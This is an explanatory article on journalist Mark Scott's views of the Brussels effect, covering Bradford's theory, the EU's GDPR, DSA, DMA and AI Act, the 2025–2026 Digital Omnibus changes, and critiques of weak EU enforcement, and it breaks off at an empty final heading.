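# Mark Scott on the Brussels effect and Europe as a global technology regulator

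## Who is Mark Scott, and what is the Brussels effect?

Mark Scott is a technology journalist who writes about how digital companies are regulated, mainly by the European Union. He covered the EU for the New York Times and then for POLITICO. Since 2024 he has written a newsletter, Digital Politics, while working at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad through the pull of the EU market, without the EU imposing them. Since at least 2018 Scott has written about whether the EU's laws on privacy, online platforms, competition and artificial intelligence become the world's rules in this way.

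### From reporter to policy analyst

Scott came to technology policy from business reporting. According to a copy of his POLITICO staff page, *Mark Scott*, he was a London correspondent for Bloomberg Businessweek and joined the New York Times as its European finance reporter during the financial crisis. He later became the paper's European technology correspondent, where he watched American companies deal with European officials. His articles there, and later in POLITICO's news pages, are reporting, so when one includes the claim that Europe sets the world's privacy rules, it is important to check who makes it. Often it will be an official, a company or an academic, and then the article is evidence only of what Scott heard and thought worth printing.

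At POLITICO he was chief technology correspondent and also wrote Digital Bridge, a weekly newsletter on transatlantic digital policy that gave him more room to argue. *Mark Scott*, a Brown University profile from his time there as a visiting fellow, links to an issue titled "I have a plan to fix social media". During the fellowship, while still at POLITICO, Scott spent more than a year studying how the EU's social media rules should work in practice, which included advising regulators and policymakers on giving outsiders access to platforms' data. He was therefore a participant in that part of EU law as well as an observer.

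He left daily journalism in September 2024, when the Atlantic Council (2024) appointed him senior resident fellow at its Digital Forensic Research Lab. The job covers comparative digital policy, including the think tank's work on the EU's platform and competition laws. He is also a research fellow at the Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance in Berlin. His Atlantic Council staff biography, *Mark Scott*, lists both posts. The think-tank analysis published under his name presents his own arguments, though its publisher has a policy agenda.

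Scott's clearest statements of opinion are in Tech Policy Press. Hendrix (2025), in *Mark Scott Joins Tech Policy Press as Contributing Editor*, announced that Scott would advise the nonprofit site part-time and contribute analysis. Two months later the site ran Scott (2025), *Why Europe's Digital Rules Should Not be Part of the Trade War*, whose title states his thesis, under the label "Perspective".

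Scott's weekly newsletter, Digital Politics, mixes reporting and opinion. He passes on what officials and researchers tell him and then judges it, often in the first person. His posts promoting the newsletter have the same tone. In December 2024, after Romania's Constitutional Court had annulled the first round of a presidential election, many people wanted to use the EU's platform law to establish what had happened online. Scott wrote on Bluesky that this "would be a mistake, imo". That is plainly his view, but a newsletter paragraph summarising a draft law or somebody else's survey is still reporting, even when it appears next to a statement of opinion.

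### How a rule made in Brussels travels

Bradford's theory explains why an EU privacy law may lead a company to change what it offers a customer in Brazil, even though the law does not require it to. In Bradford (2021), *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, she lists five conditions that must all hold at once for this to happen.

The Brussels effect depends first on market size. The EU's consumers are numerous, wealthy and fairly uniform, and few global companies can afford to lose them, so most accept EU standards in order to sell there. Besides a large market, a government needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write detailed rules and make companies follow them. Bradford ties this capacity to wealth per person more than to total output, which is one reason she expected in 2021 that China would take a long time to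 produce a similar effect.

The government must also want strict rules. The United States has had the market and the institutions for decades, but in Bradford's account it has been unwilling to regulate since the early 1990s. Strictness matters because a product that meets the most demanding standard can usually be sold everywhere, while one built to a looser standard cannot be sold in the stricter market. If two equally large markets have different rules, Bradford expects the stricter rules to prevail.

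The remaining conditions explain why the effect appears in some fields but not others. One is that the target of the rule must be unable to move away, which Bradford calls inelasticity. Capital can move to a jurisdiction with lighter rules, but consumers mostly stay where they live, so a company that wants to sell to them has to follow the law there. She therefore contrasts the EU's focus on consumer markets and the environment with the American focus on finance, where the target is far more mobile.

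Finally, it must be hard or expensive to split the product by region. Bradford calls this non-divisibility and says that it explains more than the theory's other conditions. The obstacle can be legal. Companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in another, so the most demanding competition authority decides the outcome. It can also be technical, as when engineers build privacy protection into a service and cannot easily remove it for some users, or economic, when making two versions would lose the savings that come from making one. Bradford adds that some firms could divide their products cheaply but choose not to, because they want a uniform brand or do not want customers elsewhere to feel less protected than Europeans.

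Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for cases where a company chooses to apply an EU rule worldwide. This changes no foreign law, so a count of foreign statutes would miss it. The de jure effect occurs when other governments adopt similar laws. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because a company that already follows the EU rule at home has reason to lobby its own government to impose the same cost on local competitors. Even without such lobbying, governments copy EU laws because they are detailed, exist in many languages and come with offers of technical help, which makes them a convenient template for a country with fewer regulators of its own.

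Bradford says the Brussels effect was for a long time largely an unintended by-product of building a single European market, and that officials in Brussels only later saw its uses. Scott, in his 2025 article, similarly describes the newer digital laws as "inherently more focused on internal EU issues" than on external relations.

Critics of the theory challenge it most strongly over the EU's AI law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, objects to the picture of one jurisdiction setting rules that others adopt. He contrasts it with "experimentalist governance", in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different instruments, watch one another's results and copy selectively. Crum treats the two accounts as points on a spectrum and places AI nearer the experimentalist end because its risks are less well understood than those of earlier digital services and the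 EU's law leaves much open to later interpretation. He also doubts that a few giant companies will dominate the AI market as they dominate most of the internet economy. His argument, published a year before most enforcement of the law began, concerns what is likely and allows for considerable EU influence.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a company that runs a photo-sharing app must comply with a new EU privacy law. Before the costs below, it earns €200 million a year in the EU and €500 million elsewhere. A system that satisfies the law costs €40 million a year to run.

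If the company uses that system everywhere, it also loses €15 million of advertising income outside the EU, because it collects less data there than local law allows. This brings the total to €55 million. The company could instead keep a looser system for the rest of the world at €25 million a year, and spend another €10 million on keeping the two apart, such as by sorting users by location and testing each update twice. With the €40 million for the EU system, that comes to €75 million. So the company applies the EU rule worldwide, although no government outside the EU has asked it to, and saves €20 million.

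The €40 million falls on the company either way and drops out of the comparison. What decides the matter is whether the income lost abroad is smaller than the €35 million that a second system and its separation would cost. Two changes reverse the result:

| Annual cost, € million | One strict system | Two systems | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 + 15 = 55 | 40 + 25 + 10 = 75 | One system worldwide |
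| Lost income abroad rises to 50 | 40 + 50 = 90 | 40 + 25 + 10 = 75 | Split by region |
| Second system and separation fall to 10 | 40 + 15 = 55 | 40 + 10 = 50 | Split by region |

In the middle row, the law hurts the company's business more. In the last row, better software has made it cheap to treat users differently by country. In both cases, only Europeans get the stricter version. But reputation can favor a uniform policy. If such a policy brought the company in the middle row an extra €20 million from customers who valued it, the net cost of one system would be €70 million and the company would go back to it.

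Market size matters earlier, when the company decides whether to stay in Europe. If it left, it would avoid paying for the strict system but lose its European income. It would keep €500 million less €25 million for the looser system, or €475 million, compared with €645 million if it stayed and used one system. Leaving would be more profitable only if its EU earnings fell below €30 million. The same calculation applies separately to each duty in a law, so a company can adopt one part of an EU law worldwide and follow another part only in Europe.

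### The four laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, binds organisations in the EU that handle personal data, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. These organisations need a legal ground for using the data, such as consent, and must let people see their data and in many cases have it deleted. Fines reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In October 2026, national governments agreed their position on proposed amendments to the law, ahead of talks with the European Parliament, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

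The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries from web hosts to social networks and marketplaces, and its heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those services must assess and reduce the risks they create, including the spread of illegal content, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is enforcing the act. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had accepted the Chinese-owned marketplace's plan to deal with illegal products. On 3 December, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* announced a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

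The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for a few very large companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Digital Markets Act* that it sets out in advance how they must behave, whereas older competition law punishes abuse afterwards. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. Scott's 2025 article gives 10% as the maximum for both the DSA and the DMA, but it applies only to the DMA. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* that the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 for favouring its own search results and restricting app developers. It had already fined Apple and Meta. Trunzik (2026) puts Google's fine at 0.25% of its revenue in *EU-Rekordstrafen*, far below the maximum.

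The AI Act binds companies that develop, deploy, import or distribute AI systems for the EU market, wherever they are based. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, sets strict duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, requires transparency about chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other uses alone. Separately, providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for model providers, whichever is higher in each case.

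Its dates have moved. Scott wrote in April 2025 that the Act would not be fully in force until late 2026, but a July 2026 amendment, part of the EU's Digital Omnibus package to simplify its digital rules, has postponed the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
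| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these, the bans and the model providers' duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for older systems to mark AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
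| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products |

The Commission's AI Office has begun to use its new powers. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

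## Does Scott think EU rules become the world's rules?

Scott has said that EU privacy rules become the world's rules, but he has doubted that most of the EU rules that followed would do the same. In 2018 he described the GDPR as a law that foreign governments could hardly ignore. Two years later he questioned whether the EU could repeat this with artificial intelligence, and by 2025 he was suggesting that smaller countries learn from Japan instead of simply aligning with the EU.

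### The GDPR spreads

A few months before the GDPR began to apply, Scott and his colleague Laurens Cerulus reported in POLITICO's *Europe's new data protection rules export privacy standards worldwide* that governments around the world were rewriting their privacy laws to match it, because countries that didn't risked losing access to 500 million well-off consumers. For many, they wrote, the choice was "a no-brainer". The EU also had a head start, because its privacy rules from the mid-1990s had already become the standard in most countries, with China, Russia and the United States among the few holdouts.

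Those statements are the reporters' own, and the people they interviewed agreed. Christopher Kuner, co-chair of a privacy research centre in Brussels, called what was happening the "Brussels Effect". Věra Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner, said the EU wanted to set the global standard, though she was promoting her own law. John Giles, a South African lawyer, said that countries ignoring the new standards would be left out. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian professor of law and information systems, found that at least 10 countries outside Europe had already enacted some of the GDPR's principles, according to Scientific American's *Privacy, Europe's Newest Luxury Export*. Companies such as Microsoft were meanwhile extending GDPR rights to all their users, so the law was spreading through company practice as well as legislation.

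Scott and Cerulus thought the spread of EU privacy rules would bring difficulties. In a passage that Boing Boing's *The coming EU privacy regulation will end up remaking the world's web* quoted in February 2018, they contrasted Japan with South Africa. Japan had set up an independent agency to handle privacy complaints while it negotiated a trade deal with the EU, and they judged the cost manageable for an advanced economy. South Africa had based its law mainly on Europe's rules, but for emerging countries the expense and paperwork of keeping up could be daunting. They wrote that people there might see the new rules as one more order from former colonial powers, a form of "data imperialism", though they did not make that accusation themselves.

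Eight years later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, did make it. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, published in January 2026, calls the process "regulatory imperialism". Its best evidence concerns adequacy decisions, in which the European Commission rules that another country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies can then move personal data freely between that country and the EU. A government that keeps a different law therefore stands to lose the easy movement of data, which is narrower than the market access that Scott and Cerulus described.

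An adequacy decision is still worth having. ITIF cites a study in which countries with one increased their digital trade by up to 14%. But when ITIF published, only two countries that it classes as Global South, Argentina and Uruguay, had one. Kenya borrowed heavily from the GDPR for its own law, with the EU's active support, but received no decision. Neither did India or South Africa. Such countries pay for a regulator and for compliance without getting the freer data flows that would help justify the cost. Even Japan, the easy case of 2018, had to adopt supplementary rules to protect data arriving from the EU.

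ITIF's economic figures are less convincing. It reports that restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR applied only in the last seven months of that period. ITIF also calls adopting EU-style rules mandatory while urging governments to reject them, which implies that governments have some choice.

### Why privacy might be the exception

In February 2020 the Commission floated plans to regulate artificial intelligence and to give European companies easier access to data. In *The EU is busy crafting a digital strategy*, an interview for the American business programme Marketplace, Wood (2020) asked Scott whether the EU was trying to set a digital strategy for everyone. Scott replied, "That's what Brussels would like you to think."

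Scott accepted that the GDPR had set the rules for privacy worldwide. But Europeans had led on privacy since the mid-1990s, he said, so the GDPR strengthened a position they already held, whereas nobody yet set the rules for data or AI. He also doubted that lawmakers knew enough about the technology, guessing that fewer than 5% of politicians understood it. Many civil servants had a reasonable grasp of it, but regulators could not match the six- or seven-figure salaries that technology companies were offering AI researchers. As a result, he said, officials were basing many of their rules on lobbying and on proposals from the companies.

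The shortage of expertise is a problem of what Bradford calls regulatory capacity. The lack of an existing leader is harder to interpret, because it can also favour whoever legislates first. Before the Act was adopted, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* noted that some EU policymakers were counting on that advantage. The analysis agreed with Scott that parts of the law would matter a great deal in global markets, but that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive international standard.

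Scott told Wood that laws might arrive in 2023 at the earliest and that Europe still had to show it could deliver them. The EU adopted the AI Act in spring 2024. Scott also said that the EU, with few large technology companies of its own, saw rule-making as the only way to compete with the Americans and the Chinese. Five years later, in *The European Union's New Take on Tech*, Scott (2025) emphasised a different motive, arguing that the EU had designed its digital rules more to protect its own citizens than to hold back foreign companies. The EU could have had both motives, but they imply different tests of success. A law that nobody abroad copies can still protect Europeans, even though it has failed as an attempt to write the world's rules.

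### Platforms and competition

There is little evidence of what Scott thought about the DSA and DMA as world standards during his POLITICO years. He discussed the proposals on Big Tech, a podcast hosted by Taylor Owen. The episode notes say the EU was "miles ahead" of other Western democracies, but that is the programme's wording. In the edition of his Digital Bridge newsletter titled *US privacy pitch — Putin's Western fanboys — German digital G7*, Scott reported on an alternative to a single rule-setter proposed by two American policy specialists, Susan Ness and Chris Riley. They wanted governments to agree on voluntary global standards, or "modules", that each could fit into its own law.

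Scott gave his fullest statement from the period in June 2023, after attending a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in northern Sweden. In *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, he told Hendrix (2023) that EU rules were spreading in diluted form. After 2018, he said, Americans got a "GDPR light", in which platforms gave them some of the European protections on consent and data use even though no American law required it.

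The DSA obliges large platforms to give researchers access to data. Scott thought the White House might announce a "DSA light", a voluntary version for American researchers, by December 2023. He based this on the meeting's joint statement. He said officials had taken its language on research access almost word for word from the DSA. He called the plan very tentative.

Scott thought the EU had influence because it could offer a set of finished laws, while the American message to allies was, in his summary, little more than a warning about China. But he did not accept the view in Brussels that the EU was winning by nudging the Americans towards European-style regulation, and called the result "somewhere in between". On AI, the two sides had only a two-page European draft of a voluntary code, which Scott said contained no detail. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's digital chief, had handed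 it to the US commerce secretary over lunch.

"Somewhere in between" overstated the DSA's influence outside Europe. In January 2024, shortly before the law applied in full, three Mozilla researchers and policy specialists listed changes that platforms had limited to Europe (Pershan, Madung and Shilongo, *EU's platform accountability rules are not having a 'Brussels effect'. Should they?*). TikTok offered its less personalised feed only in the EU, and Meta did the same with its updated versions of Reels and Stories. LinkedIn let users everywhere sort posts by date, but the feature worked differently for people with an EU internet address. The DSA's data access covered only research into risks in the EU.

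Pershan and colleagues suspected that platforms were protecting their advertising revenue. They were campaigning for companies to extend the changes, and one of their examples, Meta's ad-free subscription, has more to do with privacy law than with the DSA. Still, Bradford's theory predicts this pattern for a product that is easy to divide, such as a feed setting that a platform can easily switch on or off by location.

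Other governments have regulated platforms too, without necessarily copying the EU. In *A game plan for middle powers*, a March 2025 issue of Digital Politics, Scott wrote that Australia, Canada and South Korea were moving quickly to make platforms deal with illegal speech and explain how they did it. But by his account, Australia had been regulating online safety for almost a decade, so it started well before the DSA existed.

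The DMA at first seemed to have more direct followers. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, keeps a map of DMA-style laws and updated it in 2026. A year earlier its analysts had seen the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea following the EU. They now found that all three had narrowed their rules or held back from using them:

| Country | Law or bill | Position in CEPA's 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
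| United Kingdom | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | The regulator designated Apple and Google for special rules, then accepted non-binding promises and left app store fees of up to 30% alone |
| Japan | Mobile Software Competition Act | In force, but covers only Apple and Google, mainly on app store payments and interoperability |
| South Korea | Online Platform Fairness Act | A weaker replacement for an earlier monopoly bill; the government has refused to move it forward |

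CEPA attributes the change to a new emphasis on economic growth, to new competition from AI in markets such as search, and to American pressure. A simple count of similar laws would not show most of this, because the British act remains in force.

### AI and the middle powers

In his March 2025 newsletter, Scott also gave his clearest description of the EU's place in the world. He called its regulation "world-leading" and a "third way" between unrestrained capitalism and state control, but added that the EU lacked technology companies of its own. He did not say that others would adopt its regulation. He focused on what he calls middle powers, countries such as Japan, Brazil and the UK that have sizeable markets and regional influence. He suggested that other governments might do better to learn from these countries than to follow the US, China or the EU.

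Scott's main examples came from AI law. He described South Korea's proposal in passing as a copy-and-paste of the AI Act, but he did not compare the two texts, so the remark is better evidence of his opinion than of how much Korean legislators borrowed. Japan's bill interested him because it was different. It required companies only to cooperate with the government's AI efforts, and its title referred to promoting research, development and use. It also committed Japan to follow "international standards". Nobody had yet defined these, but Japan was helping to shape them by leading the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on generative AI.

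Scott concluded from this that other middle powers should choose a few issues on which they can make a difference, and that they can gain influence by hosting talks among larger powers. He used the UK as a warning because it had tried to lead on online safety, AI and competition all at once, without the economic weight or regulatory strength to do so. CEPA's later findings fit this contrast fairly well: Japan passed a narrow competition law aimed at two companies, while Britain passed a broad one and then settled for promises.

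In June 2026, Scott (2026) reviewed his first hundred newsletters in *Digital Politics at 100* and listed a Western bias among his mistakes. He had focused on capitals such as Brussels, London and Washington, where governments were retreating from AI rules, and had missed the growth of AI legislation elsewhere, which he called "a significant own goal". This self-criticism was too harsh in Japan's case, since he had written about its bill at length fifteen months earlier.

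Scott cited Brazil, Japan and Singapore as proof that AI regulation was still alive, but they differ as evidence for the Brussels effect. Brazil's bill sorts AI by risk, requires companies to assess the risks they create and divides oversight among several regulators according to how the AI is used. Enacting it would be de jure spread, in which a foreign legislature adopts the EU's design. But Brazil had not yet enacted the bill when Scott wrote, and he called it the closest match to what the EU had "just rolled back on" through the Digital Omnibus.

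Japan has regulated AI without adopting that model. It combines public money for research with voluntary guidelines and rules developed jointly with companies. Officials can issue guidance, ask companies for information and publicly shame those that do not cooperate, but they cannot fine them. Singapore is closer to a competitor. It treats AI rules as a matter of trade, and it has published what Scott describes as the world's first governance framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It is now working on technical standards that other countries could turn to as a template.

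Scott conceded that critics could call these measures voluntary guidelines more than rules. That weakens his claim that AI regulation is alive, but it doesn't suggest that EU rules are spreading, because both governments still chose something other than the AI Act. The de facto effect is still largely untested, because the duties for high-risk AI systems do not start until December 2027.

Academics disagreed about the Act's influence even before the EU adopted it. In Crum's review of their work, Siegmann and Anderljung were the most confident of its influence and described many ways it could spread. Pagallo was doubtful because the text is ambiguous and the technology may outpace it. Almada and Radu worried that the Act's success abroad would also spread a weakness, because it protects fundamental rights through product-safety law, which they consider poorly suited to this.

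Crum found little early sign that the Act was becoming a model. The declaration that closed the Paris AI summit in February 2025 echoed many of the Act's concerns but didn't name it as a source, and the US and the UK declined to sign. Crum's experimentalist account fits Scott's examples better than Bradford's theory does, because Brazil has borrowed the EU's structure while Japan and Singapore are trying different approaches.

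### The case that the effect persists

Zach Meyers, then at the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, has argued that critics are writing off the Brussels effect too soon. In *Ignore the nay-sayers* (2023), and again in Competition Policy International's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025), he argued that a market's power over foreign companies depends on how much it imports. He therefore thinks critics are using the wrong measures when they cite Europe's slow growth and lack of technology giants. The EU takes about 30% of the world's imports of services, and Europe provides 22% of Meta's revenue and 24% of Apple's. A manufacturer that dislikes EU rules can ship its goods elsewhere, but an online service is usually available elsewhere already, so it would just lose money by leaving Europe.

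Meyers also points out that nobody has offered a serious alternative. The US Congress has not passed even a federal privacy law. In 2020 Scott saw the absence of established rules as a reason for doubt, whereas Meyers thinks the lack of a competing standard helps keep the EU influential. That advantage may not last in AI, given Singapore's plans.

The import figures explain why companies stay in Europe, but not why they would apply its rules elsewhere. Meyers explains that with the example of a social network. When one person comments on another's post, the network has to link both people's data, so it cannot easily keep Europeans' data separate. This is a good argument about privacy law, but it applies less well to a feed setting.

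Scott accepts that companies sometimes comply only in Europe. After EU antitrust action, Microsoft sold versions of Windows there without its own media player or browser, and Google changed its shopping results only there. In Competition Policy International, he explains such cases by reputation. If an EU law gives Europeans a better product, a company looks bad for denying it to everyone else, but if the law makes the product more annoying, the company has good reason to keep the change in Europe. The DSA evidence doesn't fit this explanation well, because letting users make their feed less personal gives them more choice, yet TikTok offered that option only in Europe.

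One of his statistics is also ambiguous. He notes that 81% of the standards issued by CENELEC, a European standards body, are identical to global ones and takes this as a sign of European influence, but CENELEC could instead have adopted standards set elsewhere.

Meyers became more worried about the quality of EU law between the two articles. In 2025 he wrote that the EU had passed over a hundred digital laws in recent years, often in a hurry and with little thought about how they fitted together, and warned that foreign governments might stop using them as models. Weak enforcement may add to those governments' doubts. Scott reported in *Postcard from Brussels* in March 2026 that officials were struggling to give the DSA a meaningful impact.

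In *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, Kamath and Teevan say the effect is "not dead but is evolving", and want the EU to develop open protocols and standards with India, Brazil and Japan. Their proposal is close to Scott's interest in middle powers. It might preserve much of Europe's influence, but it would no longer be the Brussels effect in Bradford's sense, because the other countries would help write the rules.

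## Why does he think the EU's rulebook has underperformed at home?

Scott thinks the EU's digital laws have underperformed mainly because European authorities have been slow to enforce them, and he puts less of the blame on Washington. He has also criticised people who want to keep the laws unchanged as a model for other countries when the laws do so little for Europeans.

### Slow enforcement

In *The EU's online content rulebook isn't ready for primetime* (2024), a POLITICO article, Scott reported that strained resources and internal rivalries were already threatening to cripple the DSA before that year's European Parliament election. Under the DSA, the Commission supervises the largest platforms, and each country appoints a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for the rest. Governments had to appoint theirs by 17 February 2024. About ten had not done so by the end of March,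 according to Calvet-Bademunt, who wrote about the law for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank.

Two years later, in *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude*, Scott (2026) described a "half-baked implementation". Poland, the Czech Republic and even France had been slow to pass the national laws that give these regulators their powers. Out-of-court dispute bodies and private legal action had also achieved little so far, so citizens with a complaint had to rely on the Commission. Funders had cut support for outside research on platforms. Scott found it hard to name a meaningful way Europeans' experience online had improved since early 2024.

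*Enforcement spotlight* (2025), a review by the think tank CFG of how the EU applies its digital laws, describes a study that gives him some support. Researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence used AI models to classify Facebook posts from Polish and Lithuanian accounts in 2023 and 2024, and found no overall fall in harmful content after the DSA took effect. But the study covers one platform and two countries, and its data end in the year the law came fully into force. Scott wanted people to judge the DSA over years, since by his account the GDPR took at least five to visibly change how Silicon Valley handled Europeans' data.

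In November 2025, Scott (2025) extended the criticism to the GDPR and the AI Act in *What the European Commission and Civil Society Both Get Wrong*. He wrote that the GDPR had suffered from lax enforcement and over-complicated rules, and that the largest companies were widely thought to have used it to gain an advantage over smaller rivals. National agencies were already struggling with their duties under the AI Act, which had not yet fully taken effect. He reported that policymakers in Brussels admitted in private that the technology was outpacing the law. He concluded that many of the EU's digital rules had become "more of a paper tiger than hard-hitting oversight".

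That is too sweeping for the GDPR. The regulator in the country where a company has its EU base usually leads cross-border cases, so Ireland handles many of the biggest ones, and critics have long called Ireland the weak point. But irregular enforcement can still be expensive for companies. In May 2025, Scott's newsletter noted that Ireland had fined TikTok $600 million for failing to protect Europeans' data when sending it to China.

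### What he would loosen

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, one part of which would amend the AI Act and the other the GDPR and related laws. In an essay a week later, Scott criticised both the Commission and the many civil-society groups that had rejected the package outright. He thought most of the changes were practical and would leave Europeans with some of the world's strongest digital protections, but he objected to two of the changes.

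| Proposed change | Scott's view | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less data-protection paperwork for relatively small businesses | Acceptable | Under negotiation |
| Delay parts of the AI Act until technical standards exist | Acceptable | Adopted, but with fixed dates |
| Let companies exempt their own AI systems from high-risk checks | Unacceptable | Companies can still assess themselves, but must register the result |
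| Let companies train AI on personal data without express consent | Unacceptable | Under negotiation; member states want added safeguards |

The exemption from high-risk checks was less new than Scott suggested. The original AI Act already allowed a company to conclude that its system posed no significant risk, even if it was meant for a sensitive use such as hiring. The company had to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, which would have made dubious exemptions harder for outsiders to find. Lawmakers kept it, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, although companies still make the first judgement themselves.

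Companies were also already training AI on personal data without asking for consent. The GDPR lets an organisation use data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests do not override, and the Omnibus would confirm that AI training can qualify. Earlier in 2025, the Irish regulator had reviewed Meta's plan to train on users' data and demanded improvements, including a simpler objection form. A German court had refused to halt the training while a case continued. CFG points out that wider access to Europeans' data would mostly benefit global companies that can already train large models. This strengthens Scott's objection, because the change would do little for the European companies the package was supposed to help.

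His acceptance of relief for small firms is harder to reconcile with what he had written earlier that month. In *Europe's 'Jekyll and Hyde' tech strategy*, Scott (2025) called it a "misunderstanding" that privacy law had made it harder for small firms to compete. He had seen little evidence that strict data rules burdened them "when implemented correctly", and said almost all escaped the toughest requirements. The two positions are compatible if the paperwork comes from poor implementation, or if he merely thought cutting it would do no harm. But cutting it would not make the GDPR less of a paper tiger, and if the burden is as light as he said, it cannot do much for growth either.

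### The case against the package

The privacy group noyb said the proposed GDPR changes would massively lower protection for Europeans. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the package "effectively disapplies swathes of GDPR safeguards" for the sake of AI. The digital-rights network EDRi said the package "tears the AI Act apart". But the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small firms, saw the lighter AI duties as a relief.

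Critics also object that the Omnibus would limit people's right to obtain a copy of their own data. A December 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, called the proposal a near-verbatim copy of industry lobbying demands and warned that journalists, workers and campaigners use this right to uncover unlawful practices. The following November, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that reached a similar conclusion about employees. Uber drivers, for example, had used data requests to defend their rights at work.

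This objection is a problem for Scott's argument, and his essay does not discuss it. If public agencies enforce the law badly, individuals' ability to investigate for themselves becomes more valuable. An Omnibus that restricts that ability could weaken enforcement further.

Robin Berjon, a specialist in digital policy and technology strategy, also sorted the data provisions into good and bad, but judged them less favourably overall than Scott did. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon finds that a few provisions achieve real simplification, but more would work against the Commission's own aims.

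The Commission has been inconsistent about those aims. In November 2026 its justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026). A year earlier its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had told a summit in Copenhagen, "We need simplification and deregulation".

### Slowed, not shelved

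In early November 2025 Scott dismissed rumours that the EU would shelve parts of the AI Act and predicted a slower introduction instead. He was largely right. The European Parliament passed the AI half of the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply, and delayed them by 16 months.

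The forecast was fairly safe. Months earlier, around 50 European companies, including ASML and Mistral, had demanded a two-year pause, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had signalled that she was open to delays. Still, Scott's forecast describes the result better than his remark in June 2026 that the EU had "rolled back" its AI rules. The amendment kept the Act's risk-based structure and added bans, while simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized companies.

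The delay also differs from the one Scott had endorsed. He wanted to wait until standards existed, because without them companies could not easily show that they complied. The Commission's proposal set December 2027 as the latest start date for the high-risk rules on uses such as hiring, but would have let the Commission start them earlier once it considered the standards adequate, so companies would not have known when to be ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but the EU will face the same problem in 2027 if the standards are late again.

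The GDPR half is moving more slowly. Governments were due to vote on it in June 2026, but disagreed about its content. When they settled their position in October, they rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, according to White. They also backed fewer cookie banners and the use of sensitive data in AI development, with additional safeguards. Talks on a final text cannot begin until the Parliament agrees its own position.

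### The missing single market

Scott thinks the whole exercise misses the main reason Europe's technology sector is weak. He wrote in his Tech Policy Press essay that the EU's "original sin" is that it never completed a digital single market. A Portuguese start-up still struggles to raise money from an Italian investor and sell to a Swedish customer. Savings stay in national capital markets, employment law differs from country to country, and large investors such as pension funds avoid risky technology companies. The US and China don't face these obstacles in their home markets. By comparison, he expected changes to digital regulation to bring a marginal economic benefit at best.

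This puts him at odds with Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness became the main justification for cutting rules. Scott says Draghi blamed the EU's complex digital rulebook "without much evidence" and treated almost all regulation as a burden on growth. But the report also criticised fragmented markets and the shortage of capital for growing companies. Scott therefore objects mainly to a selective reading of the report, in which the Commission pursued deregulation and postponed the harder negotiations over capital and labour.

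Scott offers no figures of his own to show that fragmentation costs more than regulation. The two causes also overlap. The GDPR and the AI Act were meant to replace separate national rules with one set, but a start-up selling across Europe gains less from this if national agencies interpret or enforce the same law differently. Better enforcement could therefore help complete the single market.

### Europe turns inward

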